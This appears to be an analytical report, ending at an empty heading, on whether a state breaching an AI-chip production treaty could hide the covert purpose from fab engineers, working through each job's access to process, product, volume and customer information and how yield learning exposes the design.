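# Whether chip factory engineers could be kept ignorant of a covert production purpose

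## What would be hidden, and from whom

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. Only a handful of fabs can make the chips that train and run the largest AI models, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would govern AI through its hardware. States would register their production of AI chips, follow each chip to the data centre that uses it, and perhaps cap the number they make in a year. A state that signed such an agreement but kept making chips in secret would need skilled engineers to run the fab. Any engineer who understood the fab's purpose could tell an inspector, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service, so the state would have good reason to hide that purpose from its engineers. How much could it hide from them and still produce working chips?

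*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. Under Article VI, monitors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop at any plant where they could not track the chips, and the treaty's governing council could limit annual output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records.

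No such agreement on chip production is in force. ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither agreement covers chip production, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. Real cases of chipmaking against the rules therefore have to come from US export controls.

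The published judgements on covert fabs are short. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult, and that regulation backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this barrier to last for some years, then weaken as violations require less computing power and simpler plants become good enough.

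The sources barely discuss what the staff of such a plant would know. Scher and Thiergart give their judgement in a one-line note, and their entry on fab inspections lists employee interviews without discussing what employees could reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten include whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to find hidden capacity but don't elaborate. Yet a whistleblower programme can catch a covert fab only if somebody inside knows there is something to report.

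*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes three ways to cheat on an agreement: under-reporting a declared fab's output, running undeclared machines in a declared fab, and running an undeclared fab. The difficulty of building a fab in secret protects an agreement against undeclared fabs, but does much less to prevent under-reporting at a declared one.

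### How a chip is made

To design a chip, engineers describe what the circuit should do, then use software to turn that description into a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Many chip companies are fabless, meaning that they design chips but hire another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. A mask maker writes each layer of the layout onto a plate called a mask. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks.

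Inside the fab, machines build the chip on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 30 centimetres across. One machine deposits a thin film over the whole disc. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist repeatedly across the wafer. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, leaving the rest in the shape of the pattern. The cycle repeats for each layer. Between cycles, the fab implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat, cleans it and measures it. The transistors come first, and the metal wiring that connects them goes on top. The process takes hundreds of steps, and an advanced wafer commonly spends months in the plant.

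The finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, called dies. A wafer can hold hundreds of small dies but only a few dozen of the size common in AI processors. Test equipment sends signals through each die with fine probes to check whether it works. Engineers can estimate the yield, the share of dies that work, from die size and defect density. A packaging plant saws the wafer apart and mounts the good dies on a base with electrical contacts. For an AI chip, it also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind of memory, beside the processor. The packaged chips are tested again and then assembled into servers.

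Different companies often handle a chip's design, mask-making, fabrication and packaging. As a result, many of the people who work on an ordinary chip already see only part of it, even though the work wasn't divided for secrecy.

### Five separate secrets

The "purpose" of a covert factory breaks up into five facts, and a state can keep or lose each of them separately:

- the process generation, meaning the class of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm or the newer and denser 7 nm
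- the product, meaning which chip the fab makes and what it does
- the volume
- the customer, or the destination of the chips
- the fact that the production breaks a rule

An engineer could know a factory's process technology thoroughly and still not know which chip was on the wafer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC uses 7 nm-class technology to make both a mobile phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, and an AI processor, the Ascend 910B.

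It is harder to say whether the product would be hidden. Scher and colleagues remark that a chip's function is difficult to tell from its outward characteristics, but also that AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both remarks can be true, depending on the observer. Someone who handles closed boxes of wafers sees neither the memory nor the circuits, while someone with the layout open on a screen sees the circuits and someone in the packaging plant sees the memory. Even foundries that had the layout were apparently not always required to work out what a chip could do. Under a US export rule of November 2026, they can no longer assume a design's performance from the specifications that the customer provides, as Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S.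 export rules*.

A technician knows how much passes through one machine on one shift, but other people track the plant's total output. Individual products are also hard to keep track of in a large foundry because it makes so many. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, or about 24 per customer. A covert fab with a single product could not hide it among others in this way.

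Huawei appears to have hidden from the foundry TSMC that it was the real customer for a large number of chips. US trade rules restrict the Chinese company's access to goods made with American technology. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, as relayed by the technology site TechSpot, Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a smaller Chinese firm, which passed them to TSMC as its own. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND research institute, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips that matched the design and probably ended up with Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). TSMC ran the process, had the design and knew how many chips it had shipped, but the customer's name on the order was misleading.

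TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted company might have obtained the chip. Its annual report for that year says that a chipmaker's place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final use and user. TSMC had a legal interest in making that claim because it was answering the authorities' questions about the affair, and TechSpot considers it a warning sign that a small company had ordered a complex and expensive AI chip. These accounts also describe TSMC as a company and do not cover what its engineers knew or guessed.

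Unlike the other four facts, the breach of the rule does not show on the wafer. Detecting it requires comparing what the factory does with what some document permits. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, along which an automated overhead track can carry wafers. The buildings operate as one continuous fab, but US export rules treat them as two, one of which is on a restricted list. An engineer could follow a wafer from one building to the other and see only a longer production line.

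An engineer can know a lot about a fab's production and still miss a breach. Suppose a state has declared that one of its fabs makes 3,000 wafers of AI processors a month, and the fab in fact makes 4,000. An engineer in charge of etching knows the process generation because she works with it every day. She also knows the product, which is no secret in a declared plant, and can work out the monthly output from the production schedule. Everything she knows is accurate and looks ordinary, but she has never seen the declaration, which a ministry filed with foreign monitors, so she doesn't know that the fab is exceeding it.

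Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes could let employees confidentially view some of their employer's claims. In this case, an engineer would only need to compare the number the employer claimed with the one they knew from their own work.

How well the breach stays hidden also depends on what the agreement forbids. If it sets a cap or requires a register, lawful and unlawful wafers look the same, so a state can let its engineers know all the technical facts. A breach is harder to hide under a ban on all production at untracked plants, such as Scher and colleagues propose. An engineer who knows that her plant makes AI chips, and who has never met a monitor there, can work out the breach if she has followed the news about the treaty. In an undeclared fab, then, the state would have to hide what the plant makes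 or mislead the staff about its legal status.

### Ignorance and silence

A person is ignorant of the breach if he could not report it even if he wanted to, and silent if he could report it but does not. The two look alike from outside because no report arrives in either case. A state keeps people ignorant through compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information his task requires, and through cover stories, which are false but plausible accounts of what the plant makes and for whom. It keeps people silent through vetting, pay, surveillance, patriotism and fear. Those who work on covert production without knowing its purpose are unwitting staff, while those who know and keep quiet are accomplices, willing or not.

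Baker and colleagues name compartmentalization and loyalty as separate obstacles to whistleblowing, and they write that the success of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Keeping engineers ignorant reduces the number of accomplices, while keeping informed engineers silent depends on their loyalty. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the secret over the life of the project, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that nobody talks is less than 1 per cent (0.99 to the power of 500). If 20 know, it is about 82 per cent. To reach 82 per cent with all 500 informed, the state would have to reduce each person's chance of talking to about 0.04 per cent, a twenty-fifth of what it was. The 1 per cent is made up, and real colleagues influence one another, so these figures can't be used to predict what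 would happen at an actual fab. But they show why a state might go to great trouble to keep people from knowing the secret rather than try to make them loyal.

People who suspect something and decide not to ask blur the line between ignorance and silence. They have at least a suspicion they could report, so to that extent they are already keeping silent. An engineer who suspects nothing can still help an inspector as an interviewee. Baker and colleagues distinguish interviewees, who may reveal a violation without meaning to, from whistleblowers, who reveal one on purpose.

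The difference between workers keeping a secret and not knowing it matters most when people argue from history. If a weapons programme stayed secret for ten years, that shows its staff did not talk, but concluding that they did not know its purpose requires separate evidence of what they had learned.

The open question for chip factories is whether a government can keep a thousand engineers from knowing the covert purpose of their work. That depends on how chips are made and what the engineers can learn from making them. Whether a government can frighten or persuade them into silence is a matter of politics and policing, and the answer would be much the same for a missile plant.

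Those people would be hard to fool. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, few enough that they propose tracking each one. A state could not easily staff an advanced fab with people too inexperienced to recognise what they were making. Factory routines also spread knowledge. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in the company would by default know of a change to an existing chip's masks. The interviewee described software that enforces approvals, sign-off by several layers of staff, and physical tests for anomalies. This is one person's account of a normal company with no reason to hide anything. A covert producer would have to dismantle some of those routines, which exist to catch mistakes.

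## What each job in a chip factory reveals

Most fab workers never see a chip design. They see closed boxes of wafers, the machines that process the wafers, and screens that show where each box goes. A covert producer could easily put a code name on those screens. The other information workers need for their jobs would be harder to hide, because a line width or a die size means the same thing whatever the label on the box.

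### What the tracking software shows

A fab uses software called a manufacturing execution system (MES) to direct every lot (a batch of wafers that travel together, usually 25) from step to step and record what happens at each one. *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* (Cortez, 2024), a guide from a company that sells such software, lists what the system must hold for a single product: the order of the steps, the recipe for each step (the machine's program and settings), the measurements to take and their limits, and the mask for each layer. Before a machine starts, the software checks that the lot, recipe and mask belong together. Afterwards it stores the exact recipe version and settings used. All these records must refer to the same product, but the product's name can be any string of characters.

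*Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) analyses a year of data from a Bosch fab in Reutlingen, Germany, which makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics. One row shows that lot C93674.1, of part CMP211BC_2.01, went through recipe SOG02.03 on machine NN117 in the diffusion area, and gives its arrival, start and finish times. An outsider could not tell from this row that the factory makes sensors.

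People who work with such records every day could learn more. In Bosch's data, the first two characters of one field give the layer the lot has reached, so a reader can count the layers of any part. Another field sorts the plant's 216 parts into six groups by technology. The table lists the wafers in each lot, and anyone with access to all of it could work out that the plant started about 46 lots a day. Each lot also has a priority number, so staff would notice a code-named product that always went to the front of the queue.

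The customer's name is easier to keep out of the factory, since the machines can run without it. Cortez notes that companies often keep some product data in separate systems for orders and product design. He recommends connecting these systems to the factory's software to save effort and prevent errors. A covert producer would want to connect them as little as possible and send only a code to the factory.

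### How fabs already limit access

The software can restrict each account to the records its user needs. Fabs that make security chips, such as those in bank cards, already combine this with locked rooms. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) describes the rules at two fabs in Wuxi, China. Access controls separate staff so that each person knows only what their job requires. One fab has a separate room for preparing customers' layout data. The company divides its network into production, office and administration parts, and only authorised employees who configure the production systems can enter the production part. Each product receives an internal identification number, which the site can match to a customer. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), certified both fabs.

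Many other fabs have similar certificates. The German agency BSI (2023) certified a GlobalFoundries site in Singapore where mask data processing and failure analysis occupy two floors of one building and wafer production takes place in two other buildings. It also certified a site of the Taiwanese foundry UMC (BSI, 2022) and a GlobalFoundries fab in Dresden (BSI, 2026). According to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, ten of the company's fabs had passed BSI's site certification by February 2024. An engineer from one of these plants would be used to locked doors and products identified by number, so secrecy alone would not make her suspicious.

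These rules exist to stop theft and tampering, not to hide a product from the people who make it. Several people at Hua Hong would make that difficult. A designated team with specialists in every aspect of the work releases each new product. Customers have to give the site information such as specifications, process limits and test limits. Fei also counts maintenance contractors as a risk because they may need access to computers that hold layout or test data. The administrators of the tracking software can presumably read all of it.

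Someone also has to check that staff keep to the limits. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fires Staff over Suspected 2nm Leak Ahead of Mass Production* (2025) relays a report that several employees allegedly tried to access confidential data on TSMC's newest process. TSMC confirmed that routine checks had uncovered unauthorised activity. A covert producer could use similar checks to identify engineers who were getting curious.

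### Physical clues to the process and the product

SMIC still makes Huawei's phone and AI processors on the same process, now N+3. The current phone chip is the Kirin 9030, and the current AI chip is the Ascend 950. A worker can learn only about the process from features the two chips share, so she has to see something that differs between them to learn about the product.

They share the fine structure at the bottom of the chip. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030 at SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory and measured the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, in the lowest wiring layer. It was 32.5 nanometres. SMIC's lithography machines can print a pitch no finer than about 80 nanometres in a single exposure. To go finer, a fab prints a coarser pattern, coats the sides of each line with a thin film and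 removes the original line, leaving two lines in its place. A second round leaves four. STEEL Team and colleagues infer that SMIC makes its transistors this way, printing lines 128 nanometres apart to produce silicon ridges 32 nanometres apart.

An engineer can count the rounds of patterning without a microscope, because each round adds deposition and etching steps to the product's route in the tracking software. A logic chip that needs two rounds in its densest layers almost certainly belongs to the 7 nm class or a newer one. The fab can rename the steps, but the staff who run them could still recognize them.

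The upper wiring depends more on the design. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip from a similar TSMC process. The cheap chip's wiring widens to a pitch of 850 nanometres by the ninth metal layer, while the Kirin's is still at 148 nanometres in the eleventh. A person who sees the full list of masks can therefore guess whether a chip is large and fast, but not what it computes.

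Die size separates the two Huawei products much better. The Kirin measures about 140 square millimetres. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and the older Ascend 910C contains two of about 665. The largest possible die is about 850. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d when each die has area A:

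N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 450 Kirin dies, 140 Ascend 950 dies or 80 Ascend 910C dies. Inspection machines commonly find defects by comparing each die with its neighbours, so an engineer has to enter the die's dimensions, and the machine displays the results on a map of the wafer with the dies drawn on it. The map would be enough to rule out a phone chip, but not to prove that the product was an AI chip, because some server processors and network switches are just as large.

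Images of the whole die narrow down the chip's purpose further. In photographs of the Kirin, STEEL Team and colleagues could identify three kinds of processor core, six graphics units, a small AI block and several memories. One memory has four banks of 24 identical arrays each, in an orderly pattern. An AI accelerator devotes far more of its area to copies of one arithmetic block with memory close by, and this repetition is visible even at low magnification.

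Close-up images are much less informative. STEEL Team and colleagues at first mistook a slice of the Kirin, about 1.5 micrometres wide, for an unusual kind of logic circuit. X-ray chemical analysis showed that it was memory. The team were specialists and knew which chip they were examining. An engineer who sees only close-ups of defects on a code-named chip could easily fail to work out what the chip does.

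To test a finished chip, engineers must know what voltage to apply, how much current to expect, how fast the circuits should run, how large the memories are and what the chip connects to. A test engineer who has to power and cool a data-centre AI chip knows that it will not go into a phone, because such chips draw hundreds of watts, while Huawei's fastest phone core draws about 4.5 watts.

Engineers who work on the package can usually tell that a chip is an AI accelerator, because they can see its high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI explains that the memory and the processor dies sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense wiring that links them through thousands of short connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks. Few products other than AI accelerators have a package like this.

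But an AI chip can lack high-bandwidth memory. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor die. The 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and the 950PR has only 1.6. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory, partly because a purported picture shows the memory modules too far from the processor for the fast kind. If so, a packaging engineer working on the 950PR would not see the best-known sign of an AI chip, though he would still be joining two large processor dies in one package.

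### What the work itself requires

Operators and technicians load materials, respond to alarms and move the lots that the automatic transport doesn't. This requires a lot number, a machine and a next step, all of which can be codes. They also learn which machines the plant owns and see how busy their own area is. A technician who looks after masks learns somewhat more. Cortez explains that the software counts each mask's exposures because a mask may need cleaning or replacement after a certain number. Dividing that count by the number of exposures on one wafer gives the number of wafers the mask has printed.

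Equipment engineers keep the machines within their limits, and can do much of this without product wafers. In the procedure Cortez describes, staff measure a set of non-product wafers, run the process on them and measure them again. The machine returns to production only if the results are good. The engineer learns what the machine can do, which narrows down the process generation, but the test wafers carry no trace of the product.

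A process engineer responsible for one etching, deposition or polishing step needs to know the target dimensions and the materials. The product's pattern also matters, because etch speed can depend on how much of the surface is exposed, but a colleague could give the engineer that figure as a percentage. For polishing, software can calculate the right time from the measured film thickness. These engineers would know the process generation from their targets, but they could do most of their routine work without seeing the die.

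Lithography engineers, by contrast, work with the masks. They need to know how large an area each exposure covers, and they study the shapes that are hardest to print. The exposure area sets the maximum die size, but it can contain several dies, and two Ascend 950 dies might fit in one exposure if their proportions allowed it. The difficult shapes are usually tiny parts of the layout and reveal more about the process than about the product.

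The process integration engineer needs to know the whole sequence of process steps. Cortez describes an experiment in which software splits a lot of 25 wafers into groups, sends some through with a different mask or recipe, and keeps each wafer's full history for comparison. To plan this, an engineer has to know which steps affect one another, so she knows the process generation in detail, the number of wiring layers and almost certainly the die size. Her transistor measurements reveal less, because fabs take many of them on small test structures in the strips between the dies, and those structures can be identical for every product. The more she helps diagnose failed chips, the more she learns.

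Hiding the product from the mask and layout correction engineers would be very hard. Bloom, Narahari and Simha point out in *Fab Forensics* that the layout file in effect contains the entire design, and that fab staff edit it to suit the plant's machines, for instance by widening lines. They warn that a single dishonest employee could copy the file. A covert producer could remove the names the designers gave their circuit blocks, but anyone who zoomed out far enough would still see the repeated arithmetic units.

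Defect inspection engineers have the die map and many close-up images. They often also mark where the regular memory areas lie, because the machine can inspect repeating patterns more sensitively than irregular logic. This gives them a rough plan of the chip. Failure analysis engineers learn more, because they look for the physical cause of a failed test. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* quotes Randy Fish, a manager at the design software company Synopsys, who says that foundries and their customers can share layout data for this purpose. Customers typically want to know the voltage and temperature at which a chip failed. With the layout and the test conditions, these engineers have most of what they would need to recognise an AI chip.

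Product and test engineers write the test programs and decide which chips pass. A code name can hide the customer from them, but they can't set test limits for a chip without knowing how it should behave. The operators who run the finished programs need to know much less, perhaps only a file name and a count of passes and failures.

Production planners already work almost entirely with codes. The glossary of *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines a product as the state of wafers that have completed all their steps, and scheduling requires little more than that. Planners have to know how many lots to start, how long each step takes and when the customer expects delivery, so they would know the volume better than almost anyone else in the plant. Bloom and colleagues treat secret overproduction as a crime that would require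 several fab workers to act together. If management itself wants the extra wafers, nobody on the floor has to conspire, and the planner sees one more order. Shipping staff need a delivery address, but this could be a warehouse.

Packaging engineers handle the actual parts. The Singapore packaging company UTAC says in its *Public Site Security Target* (2021) that customers send it their wafers along with build instructions and test programs. For an AI chip, the build instructions would show the processor dies, the memory and how they connect. A state could keep this knowledge out of the fab by packaging the chips elsewhere, but a second group of people would then have it.

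| Job | Data the work requires | What a code name could hide | What the rest gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or technician | Lot number, machine, next step, alarms | Product, customer, recipe | Rough process generation; volume in one area |
| Equipment engineer | Machine settings, fault records, results on non-product wafers | Product, customer | Approximate process generation |
| Process engineer (etching, deposition, polishing) | Target dimensions, materials, exposed share of the surface | Product, customer | Process generation |
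| Process engineer (lithography) | Masks, exposure area, hardest shapes | Product name, customer | Process generation; upper limit on die size |
| Process integration engineer | All steps and layers, transistor measurements | Product name, customer | Process generation in full; strong hints of the product |
| Mask and layout correction engineer | Layout of every layer | Product name, customer, names of circuit blocks | Process generation; product |
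| Defect inspection engineer | Die map, memory areas, defect images | Product name, customer | Process generation; strong hints of the product |
| Failure analysis engineer | Layout, failed tests, voltage and temperature | Product name, customer | Process generation; product |
| Product and test engineer | Power, speed, memory sizes, connections | Product name, customer | Product; number of working dies |
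| Production planner | Lots started, step times, delivery dates | Product, customer | Volume |
| Packaging engineer | Dies, memory, assembly drawings, test programs | Product name, customer | Product; number of finished chips |

The last column leaves out the breach of the agreement, since none of these jobs reveals it directly.

### Which jobs could stay ignorant of the product

Operators, technicians, equipment engineers and most single-step process engineers could plausibly do their routine work without learning what the chip is for. So could planners, if they accept a code without asking about it. These jobs probably account for most of the people in the building, because a fab runs around the clock and needs several shifts of operators and technicians.

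Engineers in layout correction, failure analysis, product test and packaging, and the team that sets up each new product, could not be kept ignorant of the covert purpose unless they were given a false account of the chip that fits what they can see. Otherwise, they would have to know the truth and keep quiet.

It is harder to predict what lithography, inspection and integration engineers would work out. A lithography engineer might need to see only small pieces of the layout. An inspection engineer with a map of 140 large dies would know that the chip was big, and might conclude that it was a server processor. The integration engineer is the most likely of the three to guess correctly, because she would know that the product was a very large logic chip with many layers of fine wiring, made in the most advanced process available to her country. Few products fit that description, and she could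 probably name them if she reads the industry news.

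## How yield is raised, and what its engineers must know

In yield learning, engineers find and remove the causes of chip failure so that a larger share of the dies works. These engineers learn more about the product than almost anyone else in the fab, so a covert producer would be tempted to do without them. How much a fab needs them depends largely on die size.

### Why large dies need yield learning most

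Suppose that chip-killing defects land on a wafer at random and independently of one another. If there are D of them per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres catches A × D on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that a die catches none, which is the yield:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Multiplying this by the number of whole dies on the wafer gives the number of working dies. The table shows the results for a 300-millimetre wafer and three Huawei dies. SMIC does not publish its defect densities, so the three used here are illustrative.

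| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9030 (1.4 cm²) | Ascend 950 die (4.0 cm²) | Ascend 910C die (6.65 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87%, or 390 working dies | 67%, or 96 | 51%, or 41 |
| 0.2 | 76%, or 340 | 45%, or 64 | 26%, or 21 |
| 0.3 | 66%, or 295 | 30%, or 43 | 14%, or 11 |

Cutting the defect density from 0.3 to 0.1 gives a third more phone chips per wafer, more than twice as many Ascend 950 dies and almost four times as many 910C dies. A fab stuck at 0.3 could make as many Ascend 950 dies by processing 2.2 times as many wafers, but it would need far more machines, chemicals and electricity, all of which are hard to hide.

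Many of the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly came from TSMC, while the Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies, which lose less silicon to defects. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer of 4.0 cm² dies gives about 257 cm² of working silicon, while a wafer of 6.65 cm² dies gives about 141 cm².

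The Poisson formula exaggerates the penalty on large dies because real defects tend to cluster. Many of them land on dies that other defects have already ruined, so more of the remaining dies escape. The negative binomial formula allows for this:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A low α means that defects cluster strongly, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson predictions badly pessimistic for large chips. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses α values between 2 and 5 for a 28 nm process. With an α of 2 and 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 25 per cent for the 910C die and 39 per cent for the Ascend 950 die, compared with 14 and 30 per cent under the Poisson model. Large dies still gain the most from a cleaner process. Cutting the defect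 density from 0.3 to 0.1 would multiply the output of working 910C dies by about 2.2, and that of Kirin dies by only 1.3.

### Random and systematic defects

Both formulas describe random defects, such as a particle that falls on the wafer and breaks whatever lies underneath. Engineers can study these defects on any product, so they don't need to see the AI processor for this part of the work. If a deposition machine sheds particles, for example, they can find out from a phone chip or from a test chip, a die made only to measure and improve the process.

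Systematic defects are different because they depend on the layout. Siemens' *A new way to solve systematic failures and boost yield* describes them as failures whose frequency depends on characteristics such as the immediately neighbouring shapes. Eide's *Root Cause Deconvolution* (2014) gives an example from the early production of 28 nm chips. When four metal lines ran as close together as the rules allowed, with wide metal on either side, the inner two came out closer together than intended, so even a small particle could connect them. A chip without this arrangement would not have had the problem. In another of Eide's cases, a fab made two versions of one design on the same wafers, and one had a lower yield. That version had an extra cause of failure, which almost certainly came from its layout, since both versions had gone through the same machines.

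Engineers no longer remove most systematic defects before volume production begins, according to Andrzej Strojwas, chief technology officer of the yield software company PDF Solutions, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*. PDF Solutions' *Improve yield by addressing layout pattern systematic defects* (2023) estimates that these defects can lower yield by 2 to 4 percentage points even in high-volume production. The company sells software for finding such defects, but manufacturers report them too. Systematic defects were the main cause of early yield losses when GlobalFoundries was increasing production of 14 nm phone chips. Its engineers searched customers' layout files for patterns that had caused trouble before. They traced one short circuit to two contacts that were too close together in a single small standard circuit. The short had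 caused more than 5 per cent of the dies at the wafer's edge to fail, and the engineers fixed it by adjusting the shapes on the mask.

Test structures can replace the product here only if they contain the same patterns. GlobalFoundries engineers Desineni and Pan write in *Speeding Up Failure Analysis Using Fab and Design Data* (2017) that the test structures between the dies capture only a tiny fraction of the patterns in a large logic chip. In an AI processor, a weak pattern in the repeated arithmetic block would also recur across the die.

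IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* also lists variation between wafers and between lots as a cause of lost yield. This variation can make a chip too slow or too power-hungry to use, even if it has no defects.

### A yield problem from start to finish

This example is invented, but its steps are routine. A fab uses the same machines to make a phone chip and a code-named processor with a die of 4.0 square centimetres. Each processor wafer holds 143 dies, of which about 64 normally work.

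One lot of 25 wafers averages 59 working dies per wafer, five fewer than usual. Chance alone would rarely lower the average of a whole lot that much, so the test engineer alerts the yield engineer. She sends him the wafer number and position of each failed die and the kind of test it failed, which he can use without knowing what the chip does.

**Wafer maps.** The yield engineer plots the failures and finds 19 normal wafers and six bad ones, numbers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. Each bad wafer has only about 44 working dies, and the extra failures lie in the two outer rings of dies. He shows the maps to the process engineers, who know that uneven etching, deposition or polishing can cause a ring of failures like this. Recognising such shapes takes so little knowledge of the product that software can attempt it from the map alone. *WaferSAGE* (2026) prompts a language model with an image of a wafer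 map to identify the type of equipment most likely at fault.

**Scan diagnosis.** Engineers next find out where on the die the failures occur. Large chips have a test mode that links their one-bit storage elements into long chains. The tester shifts a string of bits into the chains, lets the circuits respond, shifts the result out and compares it with the correct answer. The chip runs no program during this test, and the bits need not relate to its normal use. Diagnosis software then looks for a fault that would have produced the same wrong bits. According to Siemens' *Diagnosis-Driven Yield Analysis*, the software combines the failed results with the test patterns, the circuit design and a layout database, which lists the segments of every wire and all its physical neighbours.

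One die is rarely enough to identify the cause. In one of Eide's examples, the software points to a possible short between two wires, but they run side by side in five layers, and the short could be in any of them. He also describes a simulation in which 470 failing dies had only two real kinds of defect, but the individual reports listed 49 possible causes. Another program then compared all the reports and found the mixture of causes that best explained them together. For a sudden problem with one main cause, Eide recommends using 100 to 200 failing dies. The six bad wafers have almost 600 between them. The diagnosis engineer compares their outer dies with those from normal wafers and finds many more shorts in the fifth metal layer, mostly where two narrow lines run between two wide ones.

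For this step, the test engineer has to send detailed failure records to someone who has the design. A fabless company often does the diagnosis itself and sends the foundry only the suspected locations, with circuit names removed. To do the diagnosis itself, the foundry needs layout data from the customer, as a Synopsys manager explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Sharing Secure Chip Data For Analytics* (2021).

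**Physical failure analysis.** The diagnosis engineer picks five dies and gives the failure analysis engineer their positions on the wafer, the coordinates and layer of the suspected short, and a picture of the layout around it. The failure analysis engineer cuts into the die with an ion beam and photographs the exposed edge with an electron microscope. He finds copper connecting the two narrow lines and sends the images to the etching and process integration engineers.

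Semiconductor Digest describes a team of engineers whose five sample dies had all failed near the edge of the chip's logic area. The engineers didn't trust so small a sample, and cutting open many more dies would have caused a long delay, so they used scan diagnosis on a larger number of failing chips.

In the invented case, the integration engineer asks a layout engineer how often the suspicious arrangement of lines occurs. The layout engineer has to share only two counts, 50,000 in the processor and 500 in the phone chip. Suppose each copy near the edge of a bad wafer has a 1 in 50,000 chance of shorting. A processor die there has one short on average, and about 37 per cent of the dies have none (exp(−1)). Of the 32 dies in the outer rings that would normally work, 12 still do, which accounts for the 20 missing dies per wafer. A phone chip in the same place has a 99 per cent chance of having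 no shorts, so the phone chip's yield has hardly changed.

**Equipment history.** Every fourth wafer is bad, which points to a machine that distributes wafers in turn among four chambers. The fab has many such machines, and the records of one lot aren't enough to identify the faulty one. The yield engineer asks manufacturing for the records of ten more lots. He searches only the steps that form the fifth metal layer and finds that one etching chamber handled all the bad wafers and none of the good ones. He gives the equipment engineer the chamber number, the dates and a description of the fault. She checks the maintenance record and finds that the ring that surrounds the wafer in the chamber has worn down.

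To fix the defect, the equipment engineer replaces the ring, and the etching engineer sets a tighter limit on wear. The layout correction engineer could also move the narrow lines apart on the mask. The integration engineer must approve these changes because a cure for one defect can cause another. In Eide's 28 nm example, better cleaning removed the shorts in the fourth metal layer. A new insulating material greatly reduced those in the sixth but also led to broken wires in the second. The fab processes some wafers with the change and some without, and the test engineer reports which group does better.

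Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, traced a yield problem in much the same way. *A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis* (Eberwein, Aglieri Rinella and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype sensor, almost 26 centimetres long, that a foundry made for a particle detector. The physicists found short circuits between its power lines, up to ten times as many on some wafers as on others. They raised the voltage slowly while a thermal camera recorded hot spots, then compared the hot spots with the layout. Of 156 faults, 147 matched layout features involving the top two metal layers, and cross-sections of two samples supported that explanation. The search for the cause did not depend on what the sensor was for. The foundry, which had introduced the two metal layers for the project and knew how to change the process, then recommended new design rules.

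### Knowing the shape without the purpose

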